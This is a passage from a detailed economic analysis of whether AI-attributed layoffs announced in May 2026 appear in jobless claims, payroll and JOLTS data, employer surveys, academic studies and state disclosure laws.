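Mass layoffs have a 60-day notice period, so many people whose layoffs were announced in May would have stayed on the payroll until July. Meta announced its layoffs almost four weeks before they took place, and PayPal's plan runs for two to three years.

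Severance pay, which Cloudflare promised until the end of 2026, can delay a claim further. In some states severance postpones or reduces unemployment benefits, and well-paid workers may see little reason to apply while the money lasts. Those who find a new job before then may never file.

Finally, some people who could claim don't. Allen's figure of one in four overstates this for laid-off workers, because the unemployed also include people who quit, people looking for their first job and people who have used up their benefits. The share of laid-off technology workers who claim is probably higher.

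The federal cuts of 2025 are an extreme case of the gap between announced job cuts and claims for unemployment benefits. Challenger had counted 284,827 government job cuts by the end of May 2025, but in one week that month, former federal civilian employees claimed only 6,717 weeks of benefits, according to the Department of Labor. Many federal workers had taken buyouts that kept them on the payroll until September, and agencies later reversed some of the cuts.

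Even if every cut announced in May 2026 had led to an immediate claim, the effect would have been hard to see. Employers announced 13,619 more cuts in May than in April, or about 3,100 more a week, while initial claims rose or fell by an average of about 8,500 a week in the first five months of the year. Announced cuts were only 3,190 higher than in May 2025, or about 700 a week. The surge in technology cuts could not raise total claims much while cuts in other sectors were falling. Low claims are therefore weak evidence against Challenger's count, which didn't imply a large rise in claims.

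### Claims after May

If notice periods and severance had only delayed the effect, claims should have risen later in the year, and at first they did. In *US weekly jobless claims increase marginally amid labor market resilience*, Mutikani (2026) reports that claims reached 229,000 in the week ended 6 June, against a forecast of 219,000. The Department of Labor reported that the four-week average rose to 219,000 and continuing claims rose to 1.795 million. Mutikani again mentioned school staff as a possible reason.

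Claims rose no further. They did not exceed 230,000 in any week of the year through November, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026), an Associated Press story. Cuts announced in May with 60 days' notice would have taken effect in July. Claims in early October were the lowest since July, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *U.S. Jobless Claims Eased Last Week to Lowest Level Since July* (2026), so in at least one week of July they were about as low or lower. From mid-September, claims stayed close to 200,000.

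In the week ended 28 November, jobless claims fell to 181,000, the fewest since May 1969. Brown (2026), in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, called this "particularly striking" because the labor force is much larger today. The forecast had been 193,000 (信報財經新聞, *美國上周首領失業救濟減至18.1萬人*, 2026). Challenger's count of announced cuts rose sharply the same month.

Later revisions may erase the record. Thomas Simons, chief US economist at the financial firm Jefferies, told the Associated Press that the number was "good, but difficult to trust" because seasonal adjustment works badly around Thanksgiving. The previous year's revision supports his doubt. Bloomberg's *US Jobless Claims Fell to Three-Year Low Over Thanksgiving* (2025) reported 191,000 claims for the week ended 29 November 2025. The department recalculates its seasonal factors every January, and by June 2026 its table showed 216,000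 for that week. A revision of the same size would lift the 181,000 to 206,000, which would still be low but far from a record.

The four-week average of jobless claims is more reliable than a single week's figure. It fell from 214,750 in late May to 194,000 at the end of November, six months after the May job-cut announcements.

Much the same happened after October 2025, when employers announced 153,074 cuts. The four-week average of claims fell from 226,750 late that month to 219,250 at the end of December and 205,250 in mid-January. On 1 May 2026, after claims had dropped to about 190,000, a summary in CPA Practice Advisor called the drop "a sign that job-cut announcements have not yet meaningfully translated into layoffs". Announced cuts had still not meaningfully translated into layoffs in November.

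The claims figures understate how hard it was to find work. Mutikani reported that in May the number of people unemployed for at least 27 weeks reached its highest level since December 2021, and the median length of unemployment rose from 11.0 to 11.6 weeks. Most states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, so some people who dropped out of continuing claims had run out of benefits without finding jobs.

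If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer people, its effect would show up in these figures before it showed up in initial claims, because companies can hire less without laying anyone off. Brown quotes one company's answer to a November business survey: "Business is growing, but we're utilizing AI to cover the workload."

### Payrolls and JOLTS

Employers added 172,000 jobs in May, compared with 115,000 in April and a Reuters forecast of 85,000, according to a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder. The unemployment rate stayed at 4.3%. To three decimals, it fell slightly from 4.337% to 4.296%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026), which also found little change in the number of people losing or leaving jobs.

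The May payroll figure could not have reflected some of the month's best-known layoffs. The official surveys count as employed anyone who worked or received pay in the pay period that includes the 12th. Meta carried out its layoffs on 20 May and Intuit announced its cuts the same day, so most of those employees still counted as employed in May.

Payrolls did not weaken afterwards either. From January to October 2026 employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month, up from 9,700 in 2025, ABC News reported. In October they added 165,000 and the unemployment rate was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics* (2026). Total payrolls can still rise while particular industries, such as technology and finance, lose jobs.

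JOLTS estimates layoffs directly. When Challenger published its May report, the latest JOLTS figures were for April. Layoffs and discharges were little changed from March at 1.7 million, while hires had fallen by 419,000 to 5.1 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). On 30 June, the bureau estimated 1,708,000 layoffs and discharges in May and lowered its April estimate to 1,667,000.

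| | May 2025 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts, all sectors (Challenger) | 93,816 | 83,387 | 97,006 |
| Layoffs and discharges, all industries (JOLTS) | 1,671,000 | 1,667,000 | 1,708,000 |
| Announced cuts as a percentage of layoffs and discharges | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Announced cuts, Technology (Challenger) | 10,598 | 33,361 | 38,242 |
| Layoffs and discharges, information (JOLTS) | 34,000 | 55,000 | 51,000 |

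The 97,006 announced cuts were equal to 5.7% of the 1,708,000 layoffs and discharges in May, and the 38,579 AI-attributed cuts were equal to 2.3%. These percentages only compare the sizes of the two counts. The announced cuts weren't all part of May's layoffs, because many were still to come, were abroad or would never put anyone out of work. The percentages may also be slightly too high. On 4 August the Bureau of Labor Statistics put June's layoffs at 1.8 million and called them "unchanged", which suggests that it had raised its estimate for May. If there were 1.8 million layoffs in May, the announced cuts would be equal to 5.4% of them.

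Challenger has little chance of counting most layoffs. About half of the private-sector layoffs and discharges in May were at establishments with fewer than 50 employees. An establishment is a single workplace, so some of these were branches of large companies, but many were small businesses that would not announce layoffs. The JOLTS figures also include people fired for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs ended.

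The JOLTS totals are so large that a change in announced cuts could easily go unnoticed in them. Layoffs and discharges rose by 41,000 from April to May, but the bureau described them as unchanged. Challenger's total rose by only a third as much.

A rise is easier to see in the information industry, which includes software publishers and web companies as well as film, broadcasting and telecommunications. Its layoffs and discharges were 50% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, and its monthly layoff rate rose from 1.2% to 1.8% of employees. This is some official evidence that the increase in announced technology cuts reflected real layoffs. But JOLTS is a sample survey, and its figures for small industries are uncertain. It also showed a much smaller increase than Challenger, whose Technology total was 3.6 times as high as in May 2025. From April to May, the two measures moved in opposite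 directions.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, concluded from the May JOLTS figures that the job market was "definitely not broken" but "also not really moving". The layoff rate of 1.1% was well within the recent range.

### How the press combined the figures

Stories about the same week gave readers different impressions depending on which number they started with. Fox Business and New Kerala led with AI as the most cited reason for job cuts. *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (Moadel, 2026), on the investment site 24/7 Wall St., led with the more than 87,000 layoffs tied to AI since January, already more than in all of 2025. Moadel wrote that the AI boom was "hollowing out white-collar tech roles". He mentioned the strong payroll figures but saw "a sharper story" in the makeup of the cuts.

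Moadel also wrote that initial claims were "up 35,000 over the prior month". That is true only if the rise is measured from the week ended 25 April, when claims were at their lowest of the year so far. From the following week, the rise was 26,000. His article includes a useful warning from a guest on the business channel CNBC that these were announced layoffs and "sometimes it just means general position eliminations".

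Other reporters covered the technology cuts and jobless claims together. Saraiva's article on the claims release reported that claims were at their highest since February and, a few paragraphs later, gave the figure of 38,242 technology cuts. She suggested the holiday as the cause of the rise and did not attribute it to the cuts, though she wrote that AI investment had come "at the expense of headcount" at some technology companies. Quartz (2026) explicitly related the same figures, writing that the announcements had "not translated into a broad rise in weekly claims", but it still described the 38,242 positions as already cut.

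Reuters stressed the labor market's stability. Its story in the Miami Herald began with the four-month high in claims but added in the same sentence that the trend was "consistent with a stable labor market". It introduced the Challenger figures by noting that layoffs were low by historical standards, and said announced cuts were only 3% higher than a year earlier. The story linked technology layoffs to AI but did not mention that AI was the most cited reason for job cuts in Challenger's report.

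The Associated Press described the same claims figure in two ways on the same day. In *US filings for jobless aid, a proxy for layoffs, rose to 225,000* (2026), published by ABC News, the agency called it "still-healthy". Its stock market report, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The Dow leaps to a record as oil prices ease* (2026), said the increase "could indicate a slowdown".

Reuters' emphasis fits the evidence best, given how little unadjusted claims had changed and how they moved later. Stable totals are still consistent with the stories about technology, because layoffs can rise steeply in one industry without changing the national figures much.

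### Stocks, bond yields and interest rates

US stocks mostly rose on Thursday, 4 June. The S&P 500 gained 0.4% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 1.7% to a record, while the Nasdaq composite slipped 0.1%. The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 4.49% to 4.47%. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the rally to lower bond yields and a 2.8% drop in oil prices, which investors hoped would ease inflation. Reuters' *Wall St ends higher; Dow claims record closing high* (2026) cited progress towards ending the Iran war as the main reason.

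Several AI stocks fell on the day that Challenger named AI as the most cited reason for job cuts, but reporters attributed the declines to results from the chipmaker Broadcom, whose shares fell 12.6%. The Associated Press wrote that Broadcom's revenue had beaten analysts' forecasts, but Reuters wrote that it had missed them. The Associated Press gave jobless claims one sentence near the end of its report and didn't mention Challenger.

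Markets did much worse on Friday, when the S&P 500 lost 2.6% in its worst day since October, the Dow lost 1.4% and the Nasdaq 4.2%, according to Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Stock market slump*. They described a sell-off in big technology companies and a surge in bond yields after the jobs report. More hiring than expected can add to inflation, which makes the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, more likely to raise interest rates. Higher rates push up bond yields and tend to push down share prices. The Miami Herald's *Wall St slides as chip stocks fall* (2026) attributed the fall to the jobs report and a retreat in chip stocks after a sharp rally.

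Before the jobs report, money markets put the chance of a quarter-point rate rise by the end of the year at 60%, according to Business Recorder. Afterwards they treated a rise as almost certain, and the Miami Herald put the chance at 98%. An Associated Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026) put it at only "better than 60 per cent" during Friday's trading, so the figures may come from different measures or different times. Investors still expected no change at the Fed's meeting on 16 and 17 June, the first under its new chair, Kevin Warsh.

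*US posts another month of strong job gains in May* (2026), a Reuters article carried by the Miami Herald, suggested that the jobs report could give the Fed more room to leave rates unchanged, though others thought the report made a rate rise more likely.

None of these market reports attributes price moves to the Challenger figures. If investors had taken the 97,006 cuts as a sign of a weakening job market, yields and fear of a rate rise would probably have fallen. Yields fell slightly on Thursday, but the Associated Press linked that to oil, and yields rose on Friday.

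Moadel came closest to making a connection. He wrote that a 10% fall in shares of the chipmaker Qualcomm on Friday showed "how the layoff narrative and the tape feed each other" (the tape is the stream of share prices). But he attributed the fall to competition in AI computers and a flat earnings outlook, neither of which is related to Challenger's count.

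## What surveys and studies show about AI and job losses

An employer's statement that AI caused a layoff doesn't prove it, because nobody can observe how many people the company would have employed without AI. Economists have looked for AI's effect by surveying managers, tracking payrolls in the industries that use AI most, and comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to automation. So far they have found few layoffs caused by AI and no clear effect on total employment. The strongest sign of harm is weaker hiring of workers in their early twenties.

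### What employers tell the Federal Reserve banks

Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI and how it has changed their workforce. It published the latest results on 1 September in *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). Firms that used AI only to search for information did not count as users.

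| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service firms using AI | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| Of those, laid off workers because of AI | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Of those, hired fewer workers because of AI | not asked | 12% | 15% |

The 2026 question covered the previous six months, which included May. The 4% with AI-related layoffs equals about 2.4% of all service firms. No manufacturers reported such layoffs, although 51% of them used AI. Among service firms using AI, 13% had hired more people because of it, and slightly more had hired fewer. Just over a third had retrained staff. At the median firm in this group, only 17% of workers used AI.

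The layoff share fell from 10% to 1% and then rose to 4%, which is too erratic to call a trend. The group of firms using AI changed greatly between surveys, and the bank doesn't report how many firms responded.

The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) uses a national survey of chief financial officers that the Atlanta and Richmond Feds run with Duke University. The main wave on AI ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025 and drew 603 responses from the survey's regular panel. The paper reports little evidence that AI had reduced employment or that executives expected it to do so soon. Larger companies did expect reductions, while smaller ones expected modest gains.

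Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of the 750 finance chiefs covered in a working paper planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. The planned cuts came to only 0.4% of all jobs, or about 502,000 out of 125 million.

Fortune called that a ninefold increase on the 55,000 AI-attributed layoffs of 2025. The comparison is shaky because the larger figure is a forecast for all employers, while the 55,000 is Challenger's count of public announcements. Spread evenly over the year, the forecast comes to about 42,000 jobs a month, slightly more than Challenger's record month and over three times its monthly average for January to November 2026. Either executives cut fewer jobs than they had planned, or most of the cuts happened without an announcement that cited AI.

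Other surveys had similar results. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of US firms were using AI and that executives expected it to lower headcounts by 1.2% over three years, which is also about 0.4% a year. In a St. Louis Fed survey described in TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*, 49% of respondents expected no noticeable effect on staffing over the next 12 months, and nearly 20% expected a slight reduction. One restaurant operator no longer needed a drive-thru position because software took the orders.

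### What managers can and cannot know

Central bank surveys of managers are better evidence than the reasons cited in Challenger's report, at least about layoffs that have already happened. Managers know whom they laid off, what those people did and whether software now does that work. They also have less reason to exaggerate in a survey than in a public announcement that investors will hear.

A manager can't observe how many people the company would have employed without AI. Answering the New York Fed's question about hiring fewer workers requires a comparison with that number, so the answers are estimates. Managers may also miss indirect effects. If a company lays off workers after losing customers to a competitor that uses AI, its managers may blame weak demand.

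The wording is also ambiguous, because a company that cuts staff to pay for data centers could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether it laid off workers in response to AI. CFO Dive reported that finance chiefs ranked cutting costs, including labor costs, among the least important reasons for investing in AI, but that doesn't rule out layoffs to pay for the investment.

Managers' forecasts deserve less trust than their reports of what they have already done. HR Dive reported in 2025 that the New York Fed had urged caution about firms' layoff predictions. About the same share of firms had predicted layoffs a year earlier, and very few of those firms had carried them out.

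### Payrolls in technology and finance

Official employment data provide a check that doesn't rely on the reasons given for job cuts. *AI's Impact* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal, reported in July 2026 that the information and financial industries had been losing an average of 28,000 jobs a month that year. These industries have adopted AI fastest, and their losses had accelerated from 2025.

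The monthly payroll survey also estimates the number of jobs in each industry. The average monthly change is the number at the end of a period minus the number at the start, divided by the months in between. If Bloomberg's average covers January to May, the two industries lost about 140,000 jobs in total. The whole economy gained more than 113,000 jobs a month over those five months, so all other industries must have gained about 141,000 a month.

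A net loss like this can come from dismissals, from companies not replacing people who leave, or both. Ryan Nunn, director of research at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, told Bloomberg that layoffs in the financial industry had not increased unusually in 2026. He thought AI might be affecting jobs there first through slower hiring and attrition. But in the information industry, layoffs in May were 50% higher than a year earlier, according to JOLTS.

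In these figures, workers also count under their employer's industry. A programmer at a bank counts under financial activities, and a programmer at a supermarket chain under retail. The information industry also includes film and television, while many firms that write software for clients belong to professional services. Financial activities include real estate. Bloomberg's headline about "tech and finance sectors" is therefore only roughly right.

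Even a perfect measurement of the decline wouldn't show what caused it. Real estate and mortgage lending depend on interest rates, film and television have their own problems, and many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Pooja Sriram, senior US economist at Barclays, told Bloomberg that some of the decline could be "productivity replacing workers". But Sriram kept hearing that firms that had committed large sums to AI were cutting costs. John Challenger was more certain, saying AI was having an impact "in a way that no technology has before".

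One reason to expect AI to affect jobs in finance is that about a quarter of them are office and administrative jobs, such as bank teller and insurance claims processor, a larger share than in any other major industry. Researchers at the California Policy Lab found that finance and insurance had the state's highest concentration of unemployment claims from workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. They wrote that AI's effects "may be starting to surface". But an industry that employs many such workers will produce many such claims in any downturn, and the researchers found no sign of widespread AI-related job losses in the statewide total.

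To separate AI from other causes, economists need to know which jobs are disappearing within an industry, but federal data are poorly suited to this. The Census Bureau can use wage records to follow workers from employer to employer, but the records arrive four to six months late and don't list workers' occupations, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026).

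### How researchers measure exposure to AI

An occupation is "exposed" to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Researchers usually start with the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a federal database, and rate each one.

In one widely used measure, published in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to rate whether such a model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model alone could do this, and half if it would need additional software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four counting fully and two counting half, would score 0.5.

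A high score doesn't mean a job will disappear. If a task takes half the time, an employer can keep half as many people or get twice as much done. The ratings are also several years old and predate today's AI agents.

The AI company Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which measures actual use. It estimates how many requests to the company's chatbot, Claude, relate to each task, and separates requests in which the user hands the task over from those in which the user works on it with Claude's help. This comes closer to measuring what people do with AI, but it covers only one company's customers.

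With either measure, researchers can rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare how employment has changed. If AI is reducing employment, the more exposed occupations should lose more jobs, or add fewer, than the rest. The comparison accounts for anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown, but not for other events that happen to affect the exposed occupations more.

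### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later, provides the best-known evidence of job losses. The three Stanford economists used payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million US workers. They followed full-time employees at a fixed group of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

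| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three less exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

For every 100 young workers in AI-exposed occupations when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as those of young workers in other occupations. The actual number was 19% below that, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

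Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the 19% gap arose because companies hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. It is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. After 2022, young workers in these occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the rate fell at least as much for them as for other young workers. A count of announced job cuts would therefore miss almost all of the gap.

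The job losses were also concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Among occupations with similar overall AI use, those one standard deviation higher in automation had about 10 percentage points less employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25. Occupations where people used AI mainly as an aid had no such decline, and had slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

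SIEPR, another Stanford institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared. The revised paper gives them some support. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so a bad job market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. Without adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with a college education halves the gap to 9 points. After further adjustment for interest rates and working from home, the gap is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. In a larger group of firms, observed only since 2021, the same adjustments shrink the gap from 19 points to 5.

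If graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller numbers are closer to the truth. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to graduates.

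Another doubt concerns timing, because exposed and less exposed occupations were diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when office workers kept their jobs more easily. Some of the later decline could therefore be a return to normal. The economists reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

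The gap is also larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. The fixed group of firms has too few small employers and too many jobs exposed to AI to represent the country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen trace most of the difference to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to revised population weights in a Census Bureau survey. They also cite a Census Bureau study of government records that found broadly consistent patterns by age and industry. They call their results descriptive and write that the data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused.

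### The studies that find little change

In its first report, in October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale measured the "occupational mix" of the whole labor market, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. The researchers found broad stability, whereas large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs at greatest risk, as they explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed about as it did after the arrival of the personal computer and the early internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

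In an update to the analysis on 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear link between AI's arrival and changes in the mix of occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results conflict with the Stanford study less than the headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations when ChatGPT came out. The group with losses was therefore less than 6% of all workers. A 21-percentage-point gap in that group equals at most 1.2% of total employment, built up over three and a half years. Ordinary movements between occupations could easily hide a change of that size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no economy-wide displacement, and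 they list this first among their results. Nunn thinks AI's effects may first appear as slower hiring.

Researchers disagree most about whether AI is causing young workers' problems. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. They reasoned that the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough employers used AI for any effect on new graduates to show. They compared new graduates' unemployment in June, July and August with unemployment in earlier summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees.

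Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly by any of these comparisons. The unemployment rate excludes graduates who have given up looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job. This made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

Both findings could be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, the number of young programmers falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that it is too imprecise to track young workers in particular occupations. It could therefore show no significant rise in unemployment even if there was a moderate one. But the household survey, unlike ADP's clients, represents the whole country.

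In a statement to Human Resources Director in October 2026, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, said that labor data showed no sign of AI taking over people's jobs on a large scale. The article gives no Lightcast figures to support her claim, but the claim agrees with the Yale and Stanford findings on total employment and doesn't contradict Challenger's count. Employers had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI by the end of July, which is less than 0.1% of American jobs and would hardly be mass replacement even if AI had caused every cut.

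### What employers report when the law asks

New York was the first state to ask employers about automation on an official form. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025, and the state's labor department added the question to its WARN notices that March. Employers must say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that tick the box then specify whether AI or another technology was responsible, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

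New York's rules on layoff notice are stricter than the federal ones. Employers generally have to give 90 days' notice. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that a layoff of 25 full-time employees triggers this requirement if they make up a third of the staff at a site. Otherwise the threshold is 250.

The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still put the number of companies citing either cause at zero on 3 December, though for "the year since" the change. It is unclear whether anyone had checked the notices filed after the spring.

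If automation had contributed to the layoffs at 2% of the companies and employers answered accurately, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box would be about 4% (0.98^160). At 10%, the chance would be almost zero. So either automation contributed to very few of these layoffs, or companies left the box empty when they should have ticked it.

Giella mentions both possibilities. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in the article, blames unclear rules: "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until New York explains what counts. A company that cut jobs to pay for AI, or because it expected AI to help later, could truthfully leave the box empty while citing AI in its press release. Companies may also be more careful on a government form than in a message to investors. Challenger would count those cuts under AI based on the press release, so its figures and New York's can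 differ even when companies report truthfully to both the state and the public.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year how many people AI had displaced, the jobs it had created and the positions they had left vacant because of it. Reporting vacant positions matters because WARN notices can't capture slower hiring. On 27 August the bill's sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

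Connecticut and California have also passed laws on AI-related layoffs. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026 and requires employers to disclose in WARN notices whether layoffs are related to AI or other technological change. The California law, which the governor signed on 30 September, is similar. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), it applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, and it leaves the existing thresholds and penalties unchanged. Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027 and that the state will publish quarterly summaries.

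No federal law requires employers to report AI-related layoffs. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. The reports would be quarterly and would also cover hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators unveil bill requiring AI layoff reporting*.

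Members of the House introduced a version in June 2026, and Giella still described the proposal as a bill before Congress in early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### What it would take to test the 40% share

To test whether AI caused 40% of May's job cuts, researchers would need to know how many of the 97,006 positions employers would have kept without AI. None of the surveys, studies or filings covers that group of positions.

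The New York Fed's 4% doesn't necessarily conflict with Challenger's 40%, because the two percentages have different bases. The 4% is a share of all service firms that use AI, including those that laid off nobody. If 10% of these firms had layoffs of any kind, AI played a part at 40% of the firms with layoffs. If half of them did, the share is only 8%. The bank doesn't publish the share of these firms that had layoffs. A survey could test Challenger's figure by privately asking employers that announced cuts in May how many of the positions they would have kept without AI. An answer of about two in five would support the figure, and a much lower one would contradict it.

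Payroll records from the companies that cited AI could show whether it caused the 38,579 cuts attributed to it. National payrolls can't, because those cuts equal only about 0.02% of all jobs. The company records would support the AI explanation if these companies kept producing as much with fewer people, while similar companies that used less AI did not shrink. They would count against it if the companies soon refilled the positions or moved them abroad, or if similar companies with little AI cut just as deeply.

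To support the claim that AI replaced workers, a study of exposure would have to find that the May cuts fell mainly on occupations whose tasks AI can do, and that more people in those occupations then left or lost their jobs. If the cuts hit receptionists, warehouse staff and programmers at the same company equally, replacement by AI would be an unlikely explanation. Young workers in exposed occupations have been leaving or losing their jobs at a falling rate, which counts against widespread replacement, but the Stanford data end in June, before many of the May cuts took effect. A study of exposure also can't test whether companies cut jobs to pay for AI, because they could cut jobs in any occupation to save that money.

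Disclosure forms are the closest to Challenger's method, since both rely on employers' explanations. They would support Challenger's 40% figure if notices with the AI box ticked covered about that share of positions. New York's count of zero is evidence against the figure, but it would contradict it only if companies that had publicly blamed AI left the box empty for the same layoffs, under rules that clearly covered their case. California may provide a better test from July 2027, because employers there accounted for 36% of the cuts announced in May 2026.
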